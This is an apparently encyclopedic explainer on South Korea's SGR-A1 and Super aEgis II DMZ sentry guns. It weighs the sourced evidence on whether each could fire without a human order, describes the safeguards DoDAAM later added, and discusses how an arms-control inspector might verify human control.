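# South Korea's DMZ sentry guns and the dispute over whether they could fire on their own

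## What the two guns are, who built them and where they were used

The SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II are South Korean sentry guns, fixed weapons that use sensors and software to detect and track people. Samsung Techwin, then a subsidiary of the Samsung group, built the SGR-A1 for the border with North Korea, and the South Korean government unveiled it in 2006. The defence company DoDAAM showed its heavier Super aEgis II in 2010. Both guns became standard examples in the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without further human action (states have not agreed on an exact definition). Whether the guns belong in that class is still an open question, since Samsung denied that its gun could fire on its own and DoDAAM said its customers had asked for a human to approve each shot.

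The guns were meant for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 km wide and 250 km long that has separated the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice. The South Korean army guards the southern side and has trouble finding enough soldiers. In 2010 the South had 655,000 troops, largely conscripts, against 1.2 million in the North, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010), and a falling birth rate would make even that number hard to maintain. Voters also wanted a smaller army. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), on the military news site StrategyPage, put the planned cut at more than a quarter over twelve years. Samsung Techwin promoted the guns on the quality of guarding as well as the number of guards, arguing that bad weather and fatigue impair people and that a machine would not tire, according to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About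 Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*.

South Korea had a model in Israel, which had already put machine guns in armoured towers along the Gaza fence for operators at a central location to aim and fire by remote control (StrategyPage, 2010). The Korean designs attracted much more argument because their makers proposed to hand so much of a guard's work to software.

### From detection to firing

When someone walks towards the southern fence at night, heat and motion sensors pick up the movement. Pattern-recognition software then distinguishes humans from animals and other objects, a function that *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes for Samsung's gun. If the software classes the shape as human, motors keep the cameras and barrel on it, a laser rangefinder measures the distance, and an alert goes to a command centre. The person is then challenged through the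 gun's loudspeaker, and a microphone picks up any answer. If there is no satisfactory answer, the last step is force. SlashGear gives the order for the SGR-A1 as an audible alarm, then rubber bullets, then live rounds.

In *A Study on Operational Concept of Military Guard and Surveillance Robots*, Seo, Lee and Hwang (2008) of the Korea Military Academy set out a scheme for guarding fixed sites with a fixed gun, a patrolling robot and troops. The gun detects and tracks the intruder, and a remote control centre receives the data. The centre then sends the robot to hold the intruder until quick-reaction troops arrive, and the troops and robot stop the intrusion together.

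Most of the dispute over the two guns concerns the final step, firing, and three terms describe who controls it. With a human *in* the loop, the gun cannot fire until a person orders it to. With a human *on* the loop, it can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it can fire by itself with nobody supervising. "Automatic firing" here means the gun fires at a target it has selected, with no human order for that shot, so it covers the last two cases.

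All three arrangements can use the same cameras, motors and electrically operated trigger. They may differ only in a software setting or a standing order to the crew, so photographs and most specification sheets cannot show what either gun could do.

### The SGR-A1

Samsung's gun stands about 1.2 m tall and weighs 117 kg. It has a low-light camera and a thermal camera, both with zoom, and its standard weapon is a 5.56 mm machine gun, the calibre of an ordinary infantry rifle. Samsung's later sales literature and some press reports from 2010 call it the SGR-1. According to IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*, the sales literature also offered an "acoustic device" whose tone could make intruders nauseous enough to drop to the ground. The literature described the product as a "remote controlled system".

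Human Rights Watch (2012) published a 2007 photograph of the gun during a test with a surrendering enemy soldier. The photograph shows that the testers had considered surrender, but not how reliably the software could tell raised hands from any other posture, or what the gun would have done next.

Published figures for the gun's reach differ. According to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, the Commerce Ministry claimed at the unveiling that the gun could distinguish people from moving objects such as vehicles at up to 1.2 miles (1.9 km) by day and half that at night. SlashGear gives 4 km by day and about half that at night. Some of the gap may come from what each figure measures, since detecting movement takes much less detail than recognising a person. But SlashGear's figure is for "identifying and tracking", so this does not fully explain the difference. The ministry's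 figure is safer to use because it comes from the project's sponsor and specifies the task.

These distances are sensor ranges, not the range of the gun. StrategyPage gives the 5.56 mm gun a maximum range of 900 m, counting fire that lands only close enough to scare someone. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* says the robot can identify and shoot a target more than two miles away, but it must have confused the two ranges. The gap between them matters for human control. On open ground, a person whom the software recognises at 1.9 km needs about twelve minutes at walking pace to come within 900 m, which gives an operator plenty of time to look at the picture and decide. At night, on the ministry's figures, this time shrinks to about a minute.

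The reported prices are also closer than they look. Crane's *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions* projected a cost of about $200,000. Agence France-Presse reported 400 million won ($330,000) for the unit the army installed in 2010, but a defence ministry spokesman told the agency that this unit combined two robots. That is about $165,000 per robot, not far from Crane's projection.

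### The Super aEgis II

DoDAAM's gun is a heavier weapon. Its standard armament is a 12.7 mm machine gun, but buyers could instead fit a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher or a portable surface-to-air missile. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, a catalogue entry, gives its range for detecting people as 3 km by day and 2.2 km in total darkness. Its sensors, much like Samsung's, are a colour camera with a strong zoom, a thermal imager, a laser illuminator and a laser rangefinder. The turret turns through a full circle at 90 degrees a second. The catalogue's figures for its weight without the weapon range from 120 to 140 kg, and StrategyPage (2011) gives about 200 kg for the armed turret.

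Gyroscopes steady the turret's picture and correct its aim after recoil, so it can also be mounted on a vehicle, according to New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2*. The 12.7 mm guns in Israel's towers have a range of 2,000 m, according to StrategyPage. If DoDAAM's gun has a similar range, it could fire on an intruder at night almost as soon as its sensors detected one, leaving the operator very little of the waiting time that the smaller Samsung gun allows by day.

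Army Guide's entry also lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the features. DoDAAM's gun therefore came to market described as able to fire autonomously, whatever restrictions the company later added.

### Who paid and who developed the guns

By the usual account, the government first funded Samsung's project in 2003. Samsung Techwin developed the gun with Korea University. The project's public sponsor was a civilian body, the Commerce Ministry, which presented the robot in September 2006. Commerce Minister Chung Sye-kyun said it could replace soldiers in front-line units.

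South Korea's commerce ministry treated guard robots as a commercial product line. In May 2007 its vice-minister signed an agreement on "public safety robots" with four robot makers, including Samsung Techwin, and four corporate customers, according to the trade journal notice *사회안전로봇기술개발MoU 체결* (2007). The customers, among them the state oil and gas companies, were to set the specifications and test the robots at each stage, so that the makers would have something they could sell. They wanted machines that could guard their sites and also detect fires or gas leaks. The border gun was thus developed alongside a civilian security business, and some features in its brochure may not have come from army requirements.

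Less is on record about who financed DoDAAM. The company was working on armed guard robots well before 2010. Seo and colleagues list an earlier fixed DoDAAM gun called aEgis. The head of the company's unmanned systems centre also co-wrote *Simulation based Design of a Mobile Surveillance Robot* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2007), a design study with Chungnam National University for a robot that carried a rifle.

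The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), South Korea's state weapons research body, cannot be shown to have had a direct role in either gun. Seo and colleagues' survey of Korean guard systems links ADD only to the XAV, an experimental vehicle, and credits the fixed guns to Samsung Techwin and DoDAAM. In August 2006, DefenceTalk reported an army plan under which ADD would lead the development of mobile robots for reconnaissance and mine detection. In *국방로봇*, a magazine article on defence robots, ADD team leader 박 (2007) called the XAV the only experience anyone in Korea had of developing a guard robot.

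That was ten months after the Commerce Ministry unveiled Samsung's gun. Either he was counting only vehicles or he did not think the gun deserved a mention, and both would be unlikely if ADD had helped to build it. ADD may still have advised on the guns or helped to test them without any public record of it.

### Trials and claims of deployment

The earliest trial on the border was a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007, according to StrategyPage, which named no source. The site reported in May 2008 that South Korea had halted plans to replace human guards along parts of the DMZ with sensors and armed robots after the sensors failed to detect people who tried to cross.

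A better-placed source, Yang's column *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, confirms part of the story. Yang, a specialist military reporter, describes a pilot project under President Roh Moo-hyun, who left office in February 2008. Samsung S1 and an SK company each supplied cameras and sensors for a stretch of the front, and the military rated both systems "unsuitable". However, Yang does not mention guns, and S1 is a separate company from Samsung Techwin. Seo and colleagues list S1's surveillance system and Techwin's armed robot as different projects. So there is good evidence that an electronic fence failed its test, but StrategyPage is the only source for the claim that armed robots failed with it.

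The military then relaxed its requirements and went ahead with the fence. Between February and June 2020, according to Yang, the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that each company outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average, some of them caused by birds or strong wind. The Joint Chiefs were collecting these figures to justify a replacement, so they had no reason to understate them, and a gun's cameras may produce fewer false alarms than fence sensors. Even so, the figure suggests that enemies cause few of the alarms on this border, and that a gun that fired at every alarm would usually be firing at something else.

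The 2010 trial is much better documented. In June the army installed Samsung's robot, armed with a machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher, at a guard post in the central section of the border. Army Technology, relying on the Yonhap news agency, reported that the army would run tests until the end of the year and place more robots along the border only if the tests succeeded. Both Army Technology and Agence France-Presse describe a human in the loop: the robot alerts the command centre, and the operator tries to identify the intruder by video and voice and can then order the robot to fire.

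Within days, news reports were describing the trial as a deployment. Agence France-Presse reported in its headline that South Korea was deploying the robot, though the spokesman it quoted spoke only of testing. Three days later, StrategyPage wrote that South Korea had begun to install unmanned gun towers along the DMZ. In April 2011 the site repeated most of that article nearly word for word, but identified the towers as DoDAAM's Super aEgis II and added that human operators controlled whether they fired. Because the 2011 article reused text about another company's gun, it is weak evidence that DoDAAM's gun was ever on the border. New Atlas, writing about the same gun, had found no information on whether anyone had deployed it there.

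DoDAAM's customers were mainly in the Middle East, and StrategyPage's 2011 article mentions exports to the United Arab Emirates. The use of a gun in the Gulf is not evidence that one was used in the DMZ, though later writing often confuses the two.

Claims about Samsung's gun have the same weakness. We Are The Mighty, a military entertainment site, describes the guns as "now deployed in the DMZ", and SlashGear writes that they may still be there. Both draw on a July 2010 report in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, published when the trial had barely started. Nobody outside the military knows how many guns South Korea installed, or whether the tests succeeded. A gun with a range of 900 m covers at most 1.8 km of front, so a continuous line along the DMZ would take about 140 of them. Officials confirmed an installation at only one guard post.

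### The border since then

Hanwha, another South Korean conglomerate, acquired Samsung Techwin in 2014. The renamed Hanwha Techwin kept pursuing the border market, but with two unmanned ground vehicles for patrol and surveillance, which it offered at an arms fair in Seoul, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ*. Dominguez and Cazalet (2021) later reported plans for six-month trials of a rail-mounted surveillance robot and of software that analyses video and sound. Hyundai Rotem also delivered two unmanned reconnaissance vehicles to the army after trials that included the DMZ, according to Shukla's *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army*.

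The business that made the SGR-A1 is now part of Hanwha Aerospace, which signed a contract in September 2026 to mass-produce the Arion-SMET, a supply vehicle that carries a remote-controlled 7.62 mm gun. Deliveries to infantry units begin in 2027. The vehicle's software can detect and track targets. The company's head of research on such systems said nobody could open fire on an AI recommendation "without human verification" (Bahk, 2026, *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield*).

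Soldiers still go into the DMZ on foot, twenty years after a minister announced a robot that could replace front-line guards. On September 21, 2026, a North Korean land mine injured three of them during an operation near the Military Demarcation Line, the border down the middle of the zone. Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, reported in October that the army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, then told the US commander in Korea that "robots and drones should go in instead". The machines under discussion are scouts, such as four-legged robots that could search dangerous ground ahead of the troops. Kim worried that one might stray across the line and set off an incident, and he and the American commander agreed that the systems would need thorough testing first.

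## Could the Samsung gun fire without a human order?

Samsung's gun could probably have fired automatically with little or no change to its hardware. It is uncertain whether Samsung ever gave it an automatic firing mode, and there is no good evidence that the army used one at the border.

People on both sides tend to confuse whether the gun could fire without a human order with whether the army allowed it to. An engineer may say that a soldier must approve each shot even though the software might let the gun fire without approval, and a roboticist may describe an automatic mode that the army might never have switched on. This confusion explains some of the apparent contradiction between the sources.

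### The evidence for automatic firing

The best testimony that the gun could fire automatically comes from Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it. In 2007 he told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which published Kumagai's article on the gun, that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human". Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, reads the remark as implying that the robot could make the decision, even if it shouldn't.

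That inference is somewhat persuasive, because Yoo could simply have said so if the gun had no way to fire without an operator. But engineers also use "should" to state requirements. For example, someone who says that a lift should stop when the doors open is usually describing a lift that does stop. The usual Korean construction for obligation also covers both "should" and "must", so if Yoo was speaking Korean or translating from it, the English word "should" is weak evidence of what he meant. The abstract of Kumagai's article is just as ambiguous. It describes the robot as firing its machine gun "if necessary", which would also be true of a gun that fires only when an operator orders it to.

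Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) are much plainer in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a California Polytechnic State University report on ethics and risk for the US Office of Naval Research. They write that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Earlier in the report, they list "autonomous firing of its weapon" among the South Korean system's abilities. If they are right, Samsung did install such a mode.

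However, they give no source for either statement. They do cite sources for other robots, such as news articles for a story that armed American robots in Iraq had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers. Their reference list includes neither Kumagai's article nor anything from Samsung.

Some of Lin and colleagues' other remarks about the gun are also doubtful. They wrote in 2008 that South Korea was already using armed sentry robots, two years before the first well-documented installation. They also wrote that the gun does not need to tell friend from foe, because anyone who enters the DMZ is presumed to be an enemy. But South Korean soldiers go into the DMZ on foot, and anyone who had discussed the gun with the army would probably have known that. Lin and colleagues were surveying all kinds of military robots as background to a discussion of ethics, so they had little reason to investigate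 one Korean gun closely.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes the same claim in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), a set of conference slides. He writes that the South Korean robot has an automatic mode "capable of making the decision on its own". Arkin had thought about this gun more than most outsiders, since it was one of the example scenarios for his research on software that would block unlawful uses of force. He also lists Samsung in connection with his work on companion robots, so he could have heard about the mode privately. But he does not say he did, and the slide gives no source.

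Velez-Green treats Lin and colleagues and Arkin as confirming what Yoo implied, which would be fair if each had learned of the mode separately, but they may not have. Lin and colleagues could have taken their description from Arkin or from another roboticist, Noel Sharkey. Their references include several of Sharkey's articles on armed robots and a 2007 technical report by Arkin, though they cite Arkin's report on whether robots can obey the laws of war, not on the Samsung gun. Arkin's line about "making the decision" resembles Yoo's remark about who should make "the ultimate decision". Kumagai's article appeared in March 2007, before Lin and colleagues wrote their report and seven years before Arkin's talk, so it could have been a source for both.

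All three accounts may therefore rest on one magazine interview. Nobody has proved this, but neither Arkin nor Lin and colleagues report having examined the gun, read its manual or spoken to its engineers. Until there is evidence that they did, it is safer to count the three accounts as one source. The same applies to the other outlets where Velez-Green finds the claim, including the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the BBC and NBC, unless one of them had its own access to the gun.

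Samsung's early advertising may once have offered better evidence. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, writes that Samsung "openly advertised" the gun's autonomy on its release in 2006, when it could supposedly detect, question and fire on an intruder without an operator. He accuses South Korea of a "rhetorical U-turn" since then. If Samsung explicitly advertised that the gun could fire without an operator, that would be an admission by the manufacturer and would make the later denials look like a retreat. A promise only that the robot "can fire" would be as ambiguous as Kumagai's abstract.

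Korea Peace Now (2020), in a factsheet against killer robots, gives the opposite order. It says the gun was first reported to need an operator, and that "various sources confirmed" only later that it could act autonomously. Neither order fits the dated statements very well. Yoo's remark and Samsung's first known insistence on human control both date from 2007, so the two accounts have coexisted almost from the start.

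### The evidence against

That first denial is also the most specific. According to a 2007 *Popular Science* article that Velez-Green quotes, Samsung "insists" that a person must engage a key before hitting the gun's "fire" button. Requiring two separate human actions is hard to reconcile with automatic firing, at least in the gun's normal use. The word "insists" suggests that the reporter had heard a different account from someone else.

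Three years later, Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak made the best-known denial, saying that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Accounts differ on whom he was addressing. Some say he was replying to *Popular Science*, probably because Velez-Green puts the two statements next to each other and writes that Huh "corroborated" the magazine's report.

Huh was almost certainly speaking to *Stars and Stripes*, the newspaper for American forces, for its July 2010 report on the border trial. Computerworld and We Are The Mighty both quote or paraphrase him and say he spoke to that newspaper. Computerworld's article, which summarizes the *Stars and Stripes* report, also repeats the denial nearly word for word. Huh was therefore describing the robots that the army had just installed for testing, not the prototype that Yoo had discussed in 2007.

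Huh's statement that the gun "cannot" fire by itself is stronger than anything else Samsung is known to have said, because it concerns what the gun is able to do. It still leaves some room for doubt, since a spokesman might say "cannot" because the gun has no such function, because the function is locked, or because the rules forbid it.

Samsung was still giving much the same account in May 2013. It told a Pittsburgh newspaper, for TribLIVE's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, that a human in a remote bunker must decide to fire. Alex Pazos, the company's director of application engineering in Latin America, said someone must switch on a trigger or "put a key in" before the robot can use lethal force.

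Pazos mentions a key, as *Popular Science* had six years earlier, and their agreement on this small detail makes it more likely that the key was real. His statement is weaker evidence of human control, because a key can arm a gun for a whole night, during which the software might fire on its own. Only *Popular Science* mentions a button that someone has to press after using the key. Pazos also worked in a region where Samsung used unarmed versions of the robot, so he may never have handled the border gun.

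The military's account matches Samsung's. Agence France-Presse reported that in the 2010 trial, an operator at a command centre could order the robot to fire. Lieutenant Colonel Kang Moon Ho, a South Korean military spokesman, told the Pittsburgh paper in 2013 that a soldier must decide whether to fire. Even Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2012 that the gun can fire "if a human grants the command".

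Samsung's sales literature also describes a gun with a human in the loop. Samsung Techwin's brochure *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems* lists the weapon as an optional extra for "remote operation", with which "the operator can provide suppression" until strike teams arrive. The brochure offers a choice between automatic and manual only for tracking, where the robot can select and follow targets by itself or an operator can pick them. Someone who had heard that the gun had an "automatic mode" could easily have taken this for a firing mode, though there is no evidence that Arkin or Lin and colleagues did.

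The brochure is undated, and the surviving copy comes from an April 2015 archive. It advertises the SGR-1 for airports, power plants and pipelines as well as borders. It is therefore good evidence of what Samsung was selling by the mid-2010s, but not of what its engineers had built in 2006.

All of these statements except Human Rights Watch's come from parties with something to lose. Velez-Green, who concludes that "we cannot be sure", argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode even if the gun had one. He quotes Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who said that the South Koreans had received "a lot of bad press" over killer robots on their border.

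The motive is plausible, but it explains less than Velez-Green suggests. Samsung was already insisting in 2007 that firing required a key and a button, five years before Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. DoDAAM listed autonomous firing among its gun's features when it brought the gun to market, so a South Korean arms maker could evidently advertise it. If Samsung would have denied the mode whether or not it existed, its denials should count for less, but they are not evidence that the mode existed.

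### The Korea Military Academy paper

In a 2008 survey of South Korean guard robots, Seo and colleagues of the Korea Military Academy write that the fixed models detect targets by day and night and can fire remotely. They do not mention automatic firing. Their account is useful because they were neither selling the gun nor campaigning against it. The sentence about the fixed models appears to name Samsung Thales, a different Samsung company, alongside DoDAAM. They probably confused it with Samsung Techwin, which the paper's photograph and table credit with the guard robot.

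Another sentence in the paper could support the opposite side. Seo and colleagues propose that staff at a remote control centre should handle the fixed robots' warnings and firing. But they appear to exempt the area along the armistice line, where the two armies face each other and for which Samsung built its gun.

They do not explain what should happen there instead. The guns might fire automatically, or soldiers posted nearby might operate them directly, without going through a distant centre. The second is more likely, given what else they wrote. They class guard duty among the jobs that robots could soon do, because remote operation and partial autonomy would be enough for it. They also write that a robot working alone would need an advanced ability to tell enemies, friendly troops and civilians apart. It would be odd for them to hold those views and also recommend, without argument,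 that guns fire by themselves on the most dangerous ground in the country.

Seo and colleagues describe their paper as a proposal for operational concepts and technical requirements, so it is not army policy. When the army tried out Samsung's robot on the border two years later, it used a command centre, so the trial did not follow the apparent exception under either reading.

### Possible, installed and used

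#### Was automatic firing possible?

An automatic gun has to find a person, aim and fire on its own. Samsung's gun could already do the first two. To fire, a remote-controlled gun needs an electrical trigger that responds to a signal from the operator's console. Samsung Techwin's brochure shows the SGR-1's console connected by optical fibre or radio and lists "firing control" among the control centre's functions. If the order to fire travels as data, a program could in principle send it instead of a person. The extra software could be quite simple, such as a rule to fire if the target is human, is within range and has not answered the challenge, but making that rule safe would be much harder than making it work.

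The key is the main reason to doubt that the gun could fire without a human order. If turning it closes a break in the firing circuit, no software can fire the gun until somebody has turned it, but if the key only unlocks a menu on the console, software could bypass it. TribLIVE reports that experts thought an operator could hack the robot to make its own lethal decisions, but it doesn't name them, and nothing indicates that they had studied the firing circuit. A wiring diagram and the specification of the link between console and gun would settle the question.

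#### Did Samsung install an automatic mode?

Lin et al. and Arkin say the gun could fire without a human order, Huh says it could not, and Yoo's remark hints that it could. They may not all have been describing the same machine. Yoo spoke about the gun in 2007, Huh spoke about the units in the 2010 trial, and the brochure covers a later product for many kinds of customer. Samsung could have built an automatic mode into the prototype and left it out of the guns it delivered, in which case Yoo's hint and Huh's denial would both be accurate.

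That is a guess, since nobody has reported that Samsung removed anything. Still, it seems somewhat more likely than not that a prototype had an experimental automatic mode. Such a mode would have been easy to add to a gun that already tracked people by itself, and it is the most natural explanation for Yoo's "should". The evidence suggests that the 2010 units did not have one, because Huh was speaking about those guns in particular and the army's procedure did not need it.

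The operator's manual for each version would probably settle this, because soldiers cannot use or avoid a firing mode that nobody has told them about. The source code would be even better evidence. The government also helped pay for the development, so an official archive may contain a list of requirements and test results. If the requirements included automatic firing, the test results should show whether it worked.

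#### Did the army switch it on at the border?

No source gives a date, a place or a witness for automatic firing in the DMZ. Lin and colleagues come closest to claiming it happened. They write that South Korea uses armed sentry robots and, in the next sentence, that the Korean system can fire autonomously, but they do not write that anyone used it that way. According to both the reports of the 2010 trial and Kang's 2013 statement, a soldier was in charge of each decision to fire.

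The army may also have had little opportunity. In 2013, three years after the trial began, Samsung spokesman Ji Sun Lee told the Pittsburgh newspaper that the company "plans to deploy" armed robots in the DMZ. This wording suggests that armed Samsung guns were not a regular part of the border defences by then. Lee may have meant additional guns, or the 2010 unit may have been removed when the trial ended.

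The standing orders for the guard post would show whether soldiers had permission to let the gun fire by itself. Orders and practice can differ, so the gun's logs would be better evidence if they recorded each change of mode and each command to fire. The military has released neither. In 2010 its spokesman declined to give details of the robots, and Kang would not say how the army was deploying them because the information was confidential.

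## The DoDAAM gun: automatic firing built, then restricted

DoDAAM, unlike Samsung, has said that its gun could fire automatically. In 2015 one of its engineers told the BBC that the original Super aEgis II had "an auto-firing system", and that the company added safeguards because customers asked for them. There is therefore little dispute that the capability existed, but it is much less clear how firmly the safeguards restrict it, or whether an outsider could check.

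### What DoDAAM first offered

The catalogue phrase "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" is limited evidence that the gun could fire on its own. The same words appear in Army Guide's listings for two other DoDAAM guns, *aEgis Robot* and *Super aEgis I Robot*, which describe guns that fire remotely when a person orders it. DoDAAM seems to have used the same stock line for its whole range. "Autonomous firing" might only mean that the gun works its own trigger after an operator has picked the target. None of the listings explains "with Safety".

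Army Guide's catalogue also lists "Simple Switching to Manual Operation Mode on Emergency" as a feature of the Super aEgis II. This implies that the gun normally runs in some other mode, but that mode could be automatic tracking, with a person still deciding when to shoot.

New Atlas' *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets*, based on a look at the gun at the 2010 Korea Robot World exhibition, describes a "fully autonomous mode" and a manual mode with more human intervention. It says that in autonomous mode the gun would be "firing first and asking questions later". This was presumably a joke, because DoDAAM built the gun with a speech interface for questioning and warning people. The reporter does not mention watching the gun fire, so the description probably came from DoDAAM's staff or brochures.

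### The BBC's visit to Daejeon

The journalist Simon Parkin watched a demonstration of the gun in Daejeon, South Korea, for his BBC Future article *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep* (July 2015). The gun detected people and gave a spoken warning, but it could not shoot until an operator entered a password to unlock the firing function and then gave a manual input to fire.

Jungsuk Park, the DoDAAM engineer, told Parkin that this was not the original design and that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also reports that DoDAAM meant the gun to carry out every step by itself. The survey relies on Parkin's article for the gun's history, so it is not independent confirmation.

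Park was not a neutral witness, since saying that the gun once fired by itself and that DoDAAM then made it safer presents the company to buyers as both skilled and responsible. But his account fits descriptions in DoDAAM's catalogue and the press from five years earlier, when the company had no controversy to answer. The gun very likely had an automatic mode. How well that mode worked is unclear, since neither Parkin nor SIPRI describes a test of it or gives an error rate.

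DoDAAM must have added the safeguards between the 2010 exhibition and Parkin's visit. The only hint that it did so early in that period is an unreliable 2011 StrategyPage article, which describes human operators controlling the gun's fire.

It is also unclear exactly what the operator's manual input authorises. SIPRI describes it as the input "that permits the robot to shoot". The operator most probably sees a person on the screen and authorises fire at that person. If a single input instead let the gun shoot whatever it detected until someone locked it again, the human would be on the loop at best.

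### Customers and sales

DoDAAM told Parkin that it had sold more than 30 of the guns, or about six a year since 2010. It named sites in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, where, according to SIPRI, the guns protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. These are the company's own figures, and it has an obvious incentive to overstate its sales. There is slightly more support for the sales to the Emirates, because New Atlas mentioned them in 2010, though that information may also have come from DoDAAM.

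SIPRI also reports an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena, a version of the gun on an unmanned vehicle, in combat in Iraq. One of the two references it cites dates from November 2005, five years before DoDAAM showed the Super aEgis II, so if the army did use an armed robot in Iraq, it was probably a different one.

### Customer demand or a removable setting?

According to SIPRI, after customers complained, DoDAAM gave the gun three modes: human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. The company said all its users had chosen the first, which requires the password and the manual input.

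One could credit the market for this restriction. No treaty obliged DoDAAM to restrict the gun, but its customers wanted a person to decide whether to fire, and the company complied. Their preference is easy to believe, because an air base is full of its owner's guards, mechanics and pilots, and a gun that fired at every human shape would mostly endanger them.

But other buyers may not share that motive. An army that guards an empty strip of land and sends no patrols in front of its guns has less to fear from a mistake. The air bases' owners might also lose interest in the safeguards if software could recognise their own staff, since their concern was errors rather than the principle of letting a machine decide to kill.

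Park also said that DoDAAM builds to customer specification, which supports a less reassuring interpretation. A customer could ask for a gun without the lock, or have an existing lock removed. SIPRI's description suggests that enabling automatic firing could be even easier. If every gun comes with all three modes and the user picks one, a buyer would not need to ask DoDAAM for it. It is unclear, though, whether customers can change the mode themselves or the factory sets it for them.

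Customer demand probably explains why the guns had safeguards in 2015. It gives little assurance about later years, because the customers who asked for the restriction can also drop it. DoDAAM's statement that *all* its users kept a human in the loop is also hard to check, because both the company and any customer who had chosen otherwise would have good reason to keep quiet.

### What an inspector could learn

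An outside inspector who examined one of these guns could not tell from its cameras, motors and trigger whether it could fire on its own, because those parts can be the same in every mode.

The gun's wiring might be better evidence of human control. A switch in the firing circuit that the operator had to hold down would be strong evidence, though someone could bypass it with a piece of wire. A password is much weaker evidence because software checks it, and a technician can replace that software with a version that doesn't ask for one.

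In a demonstration, the inspector could watch the gun track a volunteer and hold its fire until the operator entered the password, but that would show only how the owner had set the gun that day. The gun might have another mode behind an administrator's menu, or the owner might have installed the restricted software the night before.

With the source code, the inspector could look for any way for the gun to detect a person and fire without the operator. The inspector would then have to confirm that the gun was running the same code and would keep running it. The gun connects to its control post by a network cable or an optional wireless link, so the owner might be able to send it new software within minutes of the inspector's departure.

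Arms control agreements are easier to verify for nuclear missiles than for AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Experts developed detectors that could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off, and any trained specialist could check the measurement. The article argues that AI systems have no equivalent, partly because methods for interpreting neural networks are still too immature to provide conclusive evidence.

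That last difficulty matters less for DoDAAM's gun than it would for other AI systems. The gun may use a neural network to recognise people, but inspectors don't have to interpret it to find out whether the firing program waits for a button press. However, the automatic firing setting leaves no physical trace, and the gun's owner can switch it off during an inspection, unlike the neutrons a nuclear missile emits.

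Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, have worked on this problem for years. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they acknowledge that the checks a treaty needs depend partly on how hard it is to distinguish banned systems from permitted ones. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they propose measures beyond examining the finished weapon, including routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make, store or use remotely operated and nearly autonomous weapons. National intelligence services would look for anything large enough to threaten another state.

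In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that secure records can help prove that an attack took place under human control. DoDAAM's gun could record the camera picture, the password entry, the operator's input and the time of each shot, in a form that the owner could not secretly alter. After a death, investigators could check whether somebody had ordered the gun to fire.

This is a more promising approach, because what a gun did on a certain night is easier to establish than everything its software could do. But it depends on the owner fitting the recorder and handing over the data. Investigators also can't tell from a record of button presses whether the operator looked properly at the screen. A sentry gun may stand for years without firing, and in that time there would be no shots to investigate, even though its automatic mode could be ready for use.

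### Finding people without knowing who they are

DoDAAM conceded to Parkin that its gun could detect people but could not tell friend from foe. According to SIPRI, sentry guns recognise targets mainly by heat and movement, which differ little between a soldier and a farmer.

SIPRI does say, again relying on Parkin's article, that the Super aEgis II can sense whether a person has explosives under their outer clothing. This is doubtful as a general claim. The thermal camera is the only sensor in Army Guide's catalogue that seems suited to the task. It may show a cool patch where a thick object blocks body heat, but a water bottle or a book could produce the same patch.

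DoDAAM hoped to improve on this, and Parkin's article included a forecast that the gun would recognise uniforms "within a decade". In 2017, SIPRI described the work as a software update in progress. The decade ended in July 2025, and there is no public evidence that DoDAAM has delivered the update.

Cameras and software have improved a great deal since 2015, and telling uniforms apart in a sharp daylight photograph is no longer unusual, but a sentry gun has to do it at long range and in the dark. The catalogue gives a night range only for detecting a "man size target", and a thermal camera does not record a uniform's colours. Even a perfect uniform detector would identify only clothes, so it would classify an infiltrator in a stolen jacket as a friend.

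Newer guns have not clearly solved the problem of telling friend from foe either. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* reports that the Bullfrog, a robotic turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, can identify people as well as drones, but does not say that it can tell whose side they are on. Mike Clementi, who used to work on defence spending in the US Congress, told Wired that this problem is "a concern with anything that's automated", according to Tangermann's *US Military Tests AI-Powered Machine Gun*.

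### The Bullfrog turret

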